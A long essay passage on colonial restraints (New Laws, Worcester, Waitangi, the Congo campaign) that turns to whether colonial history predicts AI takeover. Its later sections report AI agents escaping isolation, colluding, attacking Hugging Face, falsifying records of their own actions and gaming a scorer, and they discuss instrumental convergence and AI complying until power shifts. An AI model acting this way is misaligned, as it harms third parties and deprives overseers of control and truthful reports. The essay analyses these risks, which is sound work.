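The New Laws' ban on enslaving native people survived. Over the next decade or so, judges in Guatemala and Mexico freed several thousand native slaves, and in 1549 the Crown forbade encomienda holders to demand labour in place of tribute. But the mines still needed workers, and from the 1570s a compulsory draft sent about 13,000 Andean men a year to the silver mines of Potosí for low wages. The New Laws clearly helped the people whom judges freed but did much less for other native people.

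### The line of 1763

In October 1763, after winning France's territory in eastern North America, George III forbade his subjects to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. His proclamation also allowed only the Crown to buy native land, and only at a public meeting with the people who owned it. Native peoples were the weaker party, but their military strength did at least as much as conscience to produce the law. British ministers wanted above all to avoid expensive wars, and a coalition of native peoples had captured several British forts that summer.

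The army had too few soldiers to guard a line more than a thousand miles long. Troops burned some settlers' cabins, and the settlers came back. George Washington, who was buying western land, privately called the proclamation "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians". In 1768 British officials moved the line west through a treaty in which the Iroquois sold land south of the Ohio River. The Shawnee and others used that land for hunting, and the Shawnee had not agreed to the sale. Colonists' anger over western land contributed to the American Revolution, which ended British authority over the region.

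The rule about purchases lasted much longer than the line. The United States adopted a version of it, and from 1790 any sale of native land legally required the federal government's approval. New York bought land from the Oneida in 1795 without that approval, and in 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Oneida could still sue over the sale. In Canada, the proclamation helped persuade most of the Supreme Court's judges in 1973 that native title to land had existed in law, and the federal government then began negotiating claims it had refused to discuss.

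### Worcester v. Georgia

The Cherokee made unusually good use of American law. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper in their own language. Georgia wanted their land, where prospectors had found gold, and declared that its laws applied there. In 1830 Congress narrowly passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president negotiate the exchange of native land in the East for land west of the Mississippi River. Many Americans across the northern states had petitioned against it.

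The Cherokee first sued Georgia in their own name, but in 1831 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not hear the case because the Cherokee were not a foreign nation. A better test case came from Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In March 1832 the court overturned his conviction and held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

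Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the governor released him in January 1833. Meanwhile, it was giving away Cherokee land by lottery. President Andrew Jackson had campaigned for removal and made no effort to stop Georgia. The remark attributed to him, that the chief justice had made his decision and should now enforce it, is probably apocryphal but fairly describes what happened. The court had no troops, and the Cherokee could not vote, while Georgia's white voters elected both the state's government and members of Congress who supported Jackson.

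In December 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the Cherokee territory in the east. Principal Chief John Ross, the national council and most Cherokee rejected it, but the Senate ratified it in 1836 with one vote to spare, giving removal the appearance of legality. Soldiers rounded up the Cherokee in 1838. About 16,000 people went west, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the journey.

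*Worcester* could not protect Cherokee homes in 1838, but it became a foundation of American law on tribal self-government and has affected which courts try crimes in Oklahoma. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation there, and Oklahoma's courts soon applied this reasoning to the Cherokee. Later judges can still narrow *Worcester*. In 2022 the Supreme Court let states prosecute some crimes on reservations and said that American law had moved away from *Worcester*'s strict exclusion of state power.

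### The Select Committee on Aborigines

Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Two years later Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the campaign in Parliament, persuaded the House of Commons to investigate how British settlers treated native peoples. His committee heard evidence from southern Africa, Australia, North America and the Pacific. In its 1837 report, the committee declared that the inhabitants of any land had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil".

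Buxton's committee recognised the problem of enforcement, so it wanted governors appointed from London, rather than settler legislatures, to handle relations with native peoples. The legislatures had an obvious interest in the land. The committee also advised against treaties because it thought the two sides were too unequal to bargain fairly.

The humanitarians had already changed one outcome. In 1835 the governor of the Cape Colony annexed a large area of Xhosa land after a frontier war. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, who sympathised with Buxton, ordered him to give it back. Settlers were furious, but they had no parliament of their own and could not stop the return. The Xhosa regained the land in 1836 and kept it until Britain annexed it again in 1847, after another war.

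Reform worked much less well in Australia. In 1838 Glenelg sent the committee's report to Sydney with a plan for officials to protect Aboriginal people in the Port Phillip District, now Victoria. George Augustus Robinson, who had removed the Tasmanians to Flinders Island, became chief protector. He had four assistants for an area about the size of Great Britain. They reported killings, but courts rejected evidence from witnesses who could not swear a Christian oath, which excluded most Aboriginal people. The legislature in Sydney cut the protectors' budget and closed the protectorate in 1849. Later "protection" boards controlled where Aboriginal people lived and worked, and took many children from their families.

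### The Treaty of Waitangi

In New Zealand, the British government tried to obtain Māori consent before settlement went further. Private buyers were already acquiring land, and the New Zealand Company, a colonising business, planned to send thousands of settlers. The Waitangi Tribunal, which now hears claims under the treaty, says in its guide *Signing of te Tiriti* that the government instructed Captain William Hobson to negotiate a treaty because it believed it needed Māori agreement to govern. Hobson and between 43 and 46 chiefs signed at Waitangi on 6 February 1840. More than 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year, all but 39 of them on copies in Māori.

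Britain also had practical reasons to negotiate. About 2,000 Europeans lived among some 90,000 to 100,000 Māori, many of whom had muskets and recent experience of war. Hobson had no army. A treaty was much cheaper than a conquest, and it strengthened Britain's claim against France.

The English and Māori texts differ on who would hold authority.

| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
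| 1 | Chiefs give the Queen sovereignty | Chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or government |
| 2 | Māori keep their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wish, and only the Crown may buy land | Māori keep *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures, and agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |
| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

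According to NZHistory, a government history site, some writers blame hasty drafting for the differences between the treaty's English and Māori texts. Others suspect that the missionary Henry Williams, who translated the treaty overnight, chose words that would win the chiefs' agreement because he thought British rule was best for them. Most chiefs could judge the treaty only by the Māori text and what Williams and Hobson told them, so the spoken explanations may have mattered more than either text.

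Ned Fletcher argues in *There’s no clash between Te Tiriti and the Treaty* that the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi can be reconciled. James Busby, who helped draft the English text, had earlier proposed a British protectorate, and Fletcher thinks Busby may have understood sovereignty as compatible with tribal self-government. The Waitangi Tribunal went further in 2014 and found that Māori had not ceded sovereignty (Morrison and Huygens, *The significance of the Treaty of Waitangi*). Its inquiry concerned the northern chiefs who signed first. Courts have continued to hold that the Crown has the right to govern.

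The difference in wording explains much of the dispute over authority, but it can't excuse the loss of land, because both texts promised that Māori could keep their land for as long as they wanted it.

### How Māori lost the land

The Crown's exclusive right to buy Māori land, called *pre-emption*, was partly meant to protect Māori from private speculators. It also removed competition, so the government could buy land cheaply and resell it to settlers at a profit. The legal historian Richard Boast, in *Te tango whenua*, thinks officials probably adopted pre-emption simply because it was standard practice in British colonies. By 1865 the government had used it to buy about two-thirds of New Zealand, including nearly all of the South Island.

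The largest sales came from Ngāi Tahu, the main South Island tribe. Between 1844 and 1864 they sold 34.5 million acres, just over half the country, for £14,750, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's later inquiry. This was about a tenth of a penny per acre. Ngāi Tahu expected the Crown to leave them adequate reserves. They kept about 36,000 acres, equal to 0.1 percent of what they had sold.

By 1859 there were as many Europeans as Māori, about 60,000 each, and the settlers had an elected parliament. Some North Island tribes had united under a Māori king and refused to sell more land. The government went to war over a disputed purchase in Taranaki in 1860, and in 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the king's main base. Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, estimates that about 2,000 Māori died fighting the Crown, along with 560 British and colonial troops and 250 Māori on the government's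 side.

London had gradually handed Māori affairs to the colonial government, although Buxton's committee had warned against this. In 1863 the New Zealand parliament authorised the confiscation of land from tribes "in rebellion", but the government also took land from some who had fought on its side. Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land* puts the total at 1.3 million hectares, and The Spinoff's *The New Zealand Wars* puts it at more than three million acres (about 1.2 million hectares). The government later returned some of this land, though not always to the original owners. The former chief justice William Martin opposed the policy in 1863, citing Ireland, where he thought confiscation had left only a "brooding sense of wrong".

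Māori lost land through the Native Land Court without military force. Laws of 1862 and 1865 ended pre-emption, the Crown's exclusive right to buy Māori land, and set up the court to turn shared tribal ownership into individual titles that private buyers could purchase. Under the 1865 law, the court could name no more than ten owners for any block. The law treated them as outright owners, though they were perhaps meant to be trustees, and many sold to pay their debts. Surveys alone could cost 20 to 25 percent of a block's value. A tribe that stayed away from a hearing risked losing its land to a rival claimant.

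An 1873 reform required every owner to be recorded, which made the land harder to manage but didn't stop sales. Government agents bought shares from one owner after another, then asked the court to divide the block. Boast reports that they often repeated this until the original owners had almost nothing left.

The table compares the main stages with New Zealand's total area of about 26.8 million hectares.

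| Stage | Land | Share of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Crown purchases, 1840–1865 | About 18 million hectares | About 67% |
| Confiscations, 1860s | 1–1.3 million hectares | 4–5% |
| Crown purchases in the North Island, 1870–1928 | About 4 million hectares | 15% |
| Private purchases, 1870–1928 | 1.5–2 million hectares | 6–7% |
| Still in Māori ownership, 1920 | About 2.1 million hectares | 8% |

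Purchases accounted for roughly twenty times as much land as the confiscations, though the categories overlap a little because the Crown bought back some of the land it had returned. The war still mattered because it broke the tribes that had been most successful at refusing to sell.

Pre-emption, the treaty's main protective rule, did not slow the loss of Māori land. During its 25 years, the land in Māori ownership shrank by roughly 4 percent a year, compared with about 2.5 percent a year between 1870 and 1920. The comparison is a little unfair because the early sales included the South Island, where few Māori lived. NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000* says that the Crown and the New Zealand Company had bought nearly 99 percent of the South Island's land by 1865. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that pre-emption kept land in Māori hands.

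The Māori population fell to about 40,000 in 1896, less than half its level in 1840, mainly because of disease and poverty. It then recovered, and nearly 900,000 people identified as Māori in the 2023 census. Māori did far better than Aboriginal Tasmanians, but the treaty does not fully explain why. Māori were also much more numerous, grew crops, lived in fortified villages when they needed to, and had guns before most of the settlers arrived.

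### The treaty's revival

In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice, James Prendergast, dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi as "a simple nullity". Māori went on citing it in petitions to Parliament and the British monarch for the next hundred years, with little success. In 1975, as thousands marched to Wellington to protest against the loss of land, Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. The tribunal could at first examine only new breaches, but in 1985 Parliament let it hear claims going back to 1840.

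The Tribunal can usually only make recommendations, but it gained influence when the courts began to enforce treaty clauses in other laws. In 1987 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring land to state-owned companies without a way to protect Māori claims, because the law that created the companies required the government to respect the treaty's principles. The ruling gave governments good reason to negotiate. In the 1990s, Waikato and Ngāi Tahu each received an apology and a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what they had lost. Both have since built large businesses with the money.

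This revival depends on laws that Parliament can change. In February 2026 the cabinet agreed to repeal or weaken treaty clauses in 18 laws, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Waitangi Tribunal issues scathing report into govt’s Treaty reforms*. Under the new wording, officials would only have to "take into account" the treaty. The law lecturer Luke Fitzmaurice-Brown, in RNZ's *‘As damaging as the Treaty Principles Bill’* (2026), warns that this would make the treaty one consideration among many. Paul Goldsmith, the minister responsible, denies that the change weakens the Crown's obligations and says he wants the law to be consistent.

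In July the Tribunal found that the cabinet had breached the treaty by deciding without consulting Māori, and it recommended an immediate pause. The government refused, as Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026) reports, although Goldsmith had conceded in May that there was no time to pass the changes before that year's election. ACT, a party in the governing coalition, wants to go further by stopping the Tribunal from examining current policy and closing it once it has heard the remaining historical claims, according to Te Ao Māori News' *ACT policy promises to end Waitangi Tribunal’s contemporary powers* (2026). Māori are about a sixth of the population, so they need allies among other voters to keep the protections they have won.

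### The Congo reform campaign

King Leopold II of Belgium acquired the Congo as a personal possession in 1885, partly by promising to suppress the slave trade there. His soldiers and the companies he licensed then forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men met their quotas and shot people who resisted. Soldiers had to account for their bullets by bringing back severed hands. Nobody took a census before the 1920s, and estimates of the fall in population range from under 2 million to more than 10 million.

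E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He realised that nobody was paying for the rubber. Missionaries gave him testimony and photographs. In 1903 the House of Commons asked the government to act, and Roger Casement, the British consul, travelled upriver to collect evidence. His report came out in early 1904, and weeks later he and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association. Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, which largely confirmed the charges.

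In 1908 the Belgian parliament took the Congo from King Leopold II, who received generous compensation. Belgium abolished the worst of the rubber system over the next four years, and the Congo Reform Association disbanded in 1913. This is probably the clearest case of a moral campaign ending mass killing in a colony. But wild rubber was running out by then, and plantations in Southeast Asia were driving down the price, so some of the violence would have ended anyway. Belgium continued to use forced labour and kept the colony until 1960. Most of the campaigners wanted better colonial rule rather than independence.

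### Leaving isolated peoples alone

Brazil's government created an agency to protect indigenous peoples in 1910. Its first director, the army officer Cândido Rondon, told his men to die if necessary but never to kill. They left gifts in the forest and tried to make peaceful contact before settlers arrived. The policy reduced shootings but did not stop infections. Officials contacted the Panará in 1973 during the building of a road, and the Panará lost about four-fifths of their people within a few years.

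Sydney Possuelo had led expeditions to contact isolated peoples in Brazil and came to believe that they did more harm than good. In 1987 he and his colleagues persuaded FUNAI, the government's Indigenous agency, to stop seeking contact unless a group was in immediate danger. Its staff now look for signs of isolated peoples from the air or on foot, and try to keep everyone else off their land. The largest concentration of these peoples lives in the Javari Valley, a reserve bigger than Austria. Possuelo made an exception there in 1996, when he contacted some of the Korubo, who had been fighting with outsiders.

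The results of avoiding contact are hard to measure because officials can't count the people directly. In the Massaco reserve in western Brazil, the government's Indigenous agency, FUNAI, estimates from abandoned camps and other traces that the population has at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250. In the same state, however, ranchers and their gunmen killed nearly all of one small group, and FUNAI guarded the last survivor's forest until he died in 2022.

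Protection also depends on the government. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who opposed new reserves, FUNAI removed Bruno Pereira as head of its work on isolated peoples in 2019. In June 2022 illegal fishermen murdered Pereira and the journalist Dom Phillips in the Javari Valley. President Lula da Silva, who took office in 2023, created a ministry of indigenous peoples and chose an indigenous lawyer to run FUNAI, but miners, loggers and drug traffickers still enter many reserves. In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups worldwide, 124 of them in Brazil, and warned that half could disappear within ten years.

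### Ineffective, or merely slow?

Sceptics can argue that these restraints were mostly useless, or even helped colonisers expand. Leopold used opposition to slavery to obtain the Congo, the Treaty of New Echota made an expulsion look like a sale, and pre-emption let the New Zealand government buy land cheaply. Defenders can point to the freed slaves in Guatemala, the end of the Congo's rubber terror and the modern settlements with Māori. The Treaty of Waitangi supports both views, since it helped Britain take New Zealand but also gave Māori a basis for compensation 150 years later.

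How long a restraint held seems to have depended mainly on who would lose by it and what they could do about it.

| Restraint | Who stood to lose | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inheriting encomiendas | Armed colonists | 3 years |
| Appalachian settlement line | Settlers and land speculators | 5 years |
| *Worcester* | Georgia, with the president's support | Georgia never obeyed it |
| Return of Xhosa land | Cape settlers without a parliament | 11 years |
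| Māori right to keep land | Settlers, who soon had a parliament | About 20 years |
| End of Leopold's rule | One king and his companies | Permanently |
| Brazil's no-contact policy | Loggers, miners and ranchers | Since 1987, with lapses |

In these seven cases, moral campaigns seem to have worked best against a small group that could not outvote or outfight the reformers, and worst where many settlers wanted the land. The cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't establish a rule.

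Better evidence would come from comparing similar places with and without a restraint. Researchers could use the University of Newcastle's massacre map to check whether killings in Port Phillip fell after the protectors arrived in 1839, compared with neighbouring districts that had none. If deaths in the Congo fell first in districts where rubber was still plentiful, reform contributed more to the decline than the market did. The return of the Xhosa land is already fairly strong evidence that conscience could matter, because Britain gave up land it had just conquered and could have held.

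A treaty wasn't essential for Indigenous peoples to gain legal rights later. Britain never recognised a treaty with Aboriginal Australians, yet in 1992 the High Court of Australia ruled in the *Mabo* case that native title had survived colonisation. However, Australian native title generally can't be revived on land that the government has granted to private owners, while New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi settlements compensate Māori for that kind of loss. The treaty probably gave Māori a stronger claim than they would otherwise have had.

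A group can also pursue a legal claim only if it survives. Ngāi Tahu could pursue theirs for nearly 150 years only because enough of them had survived as a people to keep records, raise money and choose leaders. The successful cases therefore make early legal promises look more valuable than they were for the typical group that received one.

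## Whether disease, numbers and institutions separate AI from the colonial cases

Las Casas, Buxton and Morel could change colonial policy because they belonged to the colonising societies. They could lobby the king, sit in Parliament or write for the newspapers. Nobody knows whether AI systems more capable than people would produce similar reformers.

Critics of the comparison with colonialism also point out that AI carries no germs, would develop under human law, is built by people, and may have no use for land. Another difference, the ease of copying software, works against humanity.

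### Disease

Diseases such as smallpox contributed much to the European conquest of the Americas, and software doesn't carry disease. A comparison of AI with the conquest of Mexico or Peru therefore leaves out a large part of the mechanism behind those conquests.

About 77 percent of the Old World countries in Ertan and colleagues' data became colonies, and in most of them no new epidemic preceded colonization. The Cape of Good Hope was an exception, because smallpox devastated the Khoikhoi there in 1713. In tropical Africa, disease mainly killed the invaders, who still won once they had quinine, steamboats and better rifles.

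The dates of colonisation give the objection more support. By 1750 western Europeans had colonised every country in the Americas but very few elsewhere. They had much the same ships and guns everywhere, so something else made the Americas easier to conquer. Disease is an obvious candidate, as is the lack of steel weapons and horses there. Where Europeans had a modest technological lead and no epidemic to help them, they mostly got harbours. They got nearly everything else only once they had an industrial lead. The absence of germs in the AI case therefore weakens Kokotajlo's argument that a slight edge is enough much more than it weakens Miller's, which is based on an enormous gap.

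Disease matters most to whether people would survive at all. Most of the peoples who disappeared numbered in the hundreds or low thousands, and infections often caused many of the deaths. Central Mexico still had about 1.5 million people at its lowest point. Humanity has more than eight billion, and no colonial war killed anywhere near that many. An AI system might help someone engineer a pathogen, which would not affect machines, but releasing it would be a deliberate attack rather than an accident of contact. Without disease, the colonial record is still a serious warning about subjugation, but a much weaker one about extinction.

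### Copies and settlers

Cortés landed with about 500 Spaniards and could replace his losses only when another ship arrived. Settlers were far more numerous but took years to arrive. Tasmania's colonists grew from 49 in 1803 to 12,313 in 1824, doubling about every two and a half years.

Software can multiply much faster than colonists could. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of *agents*, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in one set of security experiments. This figure is from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents outnumbered the colonists in Tasmania in 1824, although a test agent works on one task for a few days at most and can't occupy land.

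The copies could also work together. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents had joined within hours of the first message. One of them became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. The conquistadors often cooperated less well, as the wars among the Spaniards in Peru show.

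Most of the tens of thousands of agents took no part, however, and at least one that found the group's plans refused to join because it judged them malicious. Copies of an AI evidently don't always act together, but this is weak evidence that large numbers of AI systems would stay divided. The agents that joined had usually been given tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible, so the others may have had no reason to look for help.

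Copies of an AI model also have weaknesses that settlers did not. Each needs chips and electricity, which people still produce. Copies of the same model probably share its flaws, so a method that stops one may stop them all.

If these limits eased, AI would resemble Tasmania's settlers more than Cortés's company, and that would be worse for humanity. Cortés relied on the Tlaxcalans, who could have ended the siege of Tenochtitlan by going home. People could not stop an AI by withdrawing their labour if it could supply its own.

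### The argument from law and trade

Unlike the colonisers, who came from outside the legal systems of the people they met, AI systems would start out in a society with working courts, contracts and markets. They might gain more from preserving these institutions than from attacking them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, makes this argument using game theory. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have at least moderate power and pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Current law treats such a system as its owner's property. If it shared 40 percent of its owner's goals, the owner would want to replace it with one that shared 80 percent. The system would then have a reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals after being shut down. Threats of legal punishment would do little to deter it, since it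 already expects the worst outcome, which is being shut down.

The table gives the payoffs in their model. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at this stage.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty would not solve it, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the treaty.

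Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. An AI might then trade people a new vaccine for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and the two sides can repeat it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

Matthew Barnett (2024), who also disputed Kokotajlo's reading of the conquistadors, wrote in the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an earlier version of the article matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

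The article also cites evidence linking trade to peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But these results come mostly from groups or states that could hurt each other, or that lived under a government able to punish attacks, so we can't infer from them how trade affects a party that could win easily.

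### Where trade failed to protect people

The result of 1,667 trades depends on the future counting almost as much as the present. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting later trades would, in general, only increase the number needed. This is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, perhaps because there is a small chance that someone ends the relationship first. An endless series of trades is then worth

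3 / 0.001 = 3,000

which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. That is realistic for partners who trade many times a day and trust each other, but not for partners who each suspect that the other is about to strike.

The model also gives a successful attacker 5,000 once and nothing afterwards, whereas real conquerors kept collecting revenue. The East India Company had traded profitably in Bengal for more than a century before the Battle of Plassey, and it paid for much of the cloth it bought with silver shipped from Europe. After 1765 it could pay with Bengal's own taxes. The trade did not keep Bengal safe, because conquest was more profitable.

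Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AI systems became better than people at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. An AI system with too few chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it valued more.

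They acknowledge that the answer depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the limit, AI systems would do better to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage means only that the weaker side has something to sell, and its earnings may not cover the cost of the resources it uses. In Tasmania, colonists could earn more by grazing sheep on the grasslands than from anything the inhabitants could have offered them to leave the land alone.

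### Obeying until the balance shifts

Another reply is that AI systems could obey the law for as long as they had to and then stop. Colonisers often did this, and they didn't need a secret plan. The English traders who deferred to Mughal officials in 1650 weren't planning to conquer Bengal, but by the Battle of Plassey in 1757 their successors had a stronger army and faced a weaker government.

The Treaty of Waitangi followed the same course in two decades. Britain negotiated while Māori vastly outnumbered the settlers, and the colonial government went to war over land soon after the two populations became equal in size. An honest promise can fail in this way, so an AI system that is sincere today might still behave differently after a large shift in power.

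Defenders of the trade argument reply that AI systems would not form a single bloc. They would have to deal with one another, and each would benefit from secure property. A system that helped rob humans would weaken the rule that protected it from other systems. Most countries could seize the savings of everyone over 80, but they don't, partly because younger people expect to grow old. AI systems would also become obsolete as newer ones appeared, so they might have reason to support a rule that protects the obsolete.

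This is a good reason to expect order among AI systems, but the colonial record shows that such an order can exclude the weaker party. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, including a duty to notify one another. Secure property rights in nineteenth-century London did not protect the owners of land in the Waikato. Unlike old people in rich countries, the peoples of the Congo also had no votes or families in Brussels.

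Humans would have one advantage, because they would write the first version of the law. Salib and Goldstein would use it to attach conditions to AI rights. An AI system could keep its property only while it refrained from using its wealth to become more dangerous, and it would have no right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. They accept that if AI systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, legal rights might no longer give them enough reason to keep the peace. In their final model, lasting trade and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, so the result depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do.

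China and the Ottoman Empire, which foreign merchants and creditors preferred to preserve, are probably the best historical support for the trade argument. Both survived for a long time but lost some control over their own affairs, so trade is a better reason to expect humanity to survive than to stay in charge.

### People build and host AI

The largest difference between AI and the colonial cases is that AI developers choose what to train a system on, which behaviour to reward, how to test the result and whether to run it at all. The colonised societies had no equivalent control over the people who arrived. Cortés came to Mexico with his aims already formed, and the Aztecs could only react to them.

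Comparing humanity to the Aztecs can also encourage fatalism. People who think the outcome is settled have little reason to demand regulation or better safeguards, though both could still affect what companies build. The argument against fatalism should not assume that Native Americans were powerless because Europeans were already committed to destroying them, since some did affect the outcome. The Mapuche kept their land for nearly three centuries by fighting well and adopting the horse, and Tlaxcala's decision to support Cortés may have decided the outcome in Mexico. If weaker parties could sometimes change the result against colonisers they had not created, humans should have more influence over the outcome with AI, which they are building themselves.

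However, building something doesn't guarantee control of it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how AI agents escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents in the unauthorised group took part. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents also falsified the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

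METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. The exact figures may therefore change, but probably not the main finding that isolation failed and hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had ordered.

The incident also shows that the agents depended on people to run them. Their activity dropped off after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, but an agent can do nothing after its run ends unless someone restarts it. Moctezuma had no such control over whether the Spaniards in his city could act.

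AI systems now need people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. Capable robots could end this dependence, perhaps as quickly as malaria stopped protecting Africa's interior from colonization.

The Mamluks of Egypt, though not a colonial case, are a closer parallel to a ruler losing control of something he created. Egypt's sultans chose and bought enslaved boys, converted them to Islam and supervised their training as elite soldiers. In 1250, Mamluk officers killed the new sultan and took over the state. This shows that a ruler can train and feed an army and still lose control of it, but one case can't show how often this happens. Many rulers used slave soldiers for generations without losing power.

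### Land, energy and motive

Spaniards wanted gold and labour, and British settlers wanted pasture. Sceptics say that AI wants nothing, because it doesn't eat, has no children to provide for, and acts only when someone gives it a task. On this view, the colonial cases are irrelevant because they involved people competing for things both sides needed.

The usual explanation for why an AI would seek power is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains that an AI system with a goal may discover that money and power help with nearly everything and start to accumulate them, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. This can happen without hunger or hatred. The East India Company's shareholders wanted dividends and had no particular wish to govern Bengal, but the company ended up governing it.

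The Hugging Face attack is a small example of a harmless-looking goal leading to harmful behaviour. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how an automatic scorer would mark their work. Many had tasks that could not be done as instructed, so they looked for another way to get a passing mark, and this led them to attack a company unconnected to the test. They were not seeking power or wealth in general, and cheating on a test is far from trying to take over the world. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can acquire aims nobody gave them, but it is only weak evidence that they would aim to control humanity's resources.

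If AI systems sought resources, they would want energy, chips and sites for data centres. People can supply these and profit, as Chinese merchants did from foreign trade. The danger would come if AI systems needed so much that too little was left for people, and could also do without human workers. This would resemble the colonisation of Tasmania. If they needed human labour or cooperation, India or Qing China would be a better comparison.

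Nobody can say yet which of these is more likely, and this uncertainty seriously weakens the argument from colonial history. The colonial cases all involved people, whose wants we understand fairly well. If we know settlers want pasture, we can predict where they will go and whom they will displace. We can predict much less from a technological lead when we don't know the newcomer's aims.

### Time to adapt

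Japan introduced conscription 20 years after Perry arrived, and the shogunate had known about China's defeat for a decade before his arrival. Whether humanity has as much time depends on how soon companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Salib and Goldstein collect several forecasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI before 2029, which would leave about three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50 percent chance by 2030. Thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, which would leave roughly as much time as Japan had. The heads of AI companies benefit when investors expect fast progress, but the researchers' survey is old for a field that has changed so quickly.

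Time helps the weaker side only if it can catch up. Egypt and Burma both lost despite decades of warning. A rifle that Japan bought in 1865 was still useful five years later, but Ethiopia, which had closed much of the gap by 1896, had fallen far behind again by 1936. If AI systems help design their successors, the gap could widen while governments are still passing their first laws.

People can also use AI to defend themselves against AI, much as Menelik used European rifles against Italy. Competing companies sell access to their models, and governments can use them to look for security flaws or monitor other systems. The Aztecs had no option this good in 1519. But an AI used for defense could work for the other side, a risk Menelik did not face with his rifles.

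Getting the new technology early can also lead members of the weaker side to use it against one another. In 1818 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika began using muskets against other Māori tribes, who still fought with weapons of wood and stone. His captives prepared flax, which he traded for more muskets. Other tribes had to buy guns too or risk being defeated and captured. By 1837 Māori had fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids against one another. They suffered terribly as a people, even though each tribe had acted sensibly, but the guns and the experience later made them much harder for Britain to conquer.

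Governments and companies now face a similar choice about AI, since each can see what a rival might do with a lead. Carvalho thinks competition between countries and a desperate need for economic growth will keep governments from slowing AI down. If he is right, the warning will be less useful than it was in Japan, where a foreign threat helped unite the country. Humanity has no central government to do what the Meiji government did. Its states have so far treated one another as the more familiar danger, as Tlaxcala's leaders treated the Aztecs.

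### Cultural devastation

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, takes a different lesson from colonialism. He worries less about AI systems escaping human control than about the people who own them. He explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thinks the closest precedent is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. Such a disaster could happen without extermination, but he writes that most of humanity could be "immiserated and possibly exterminated".

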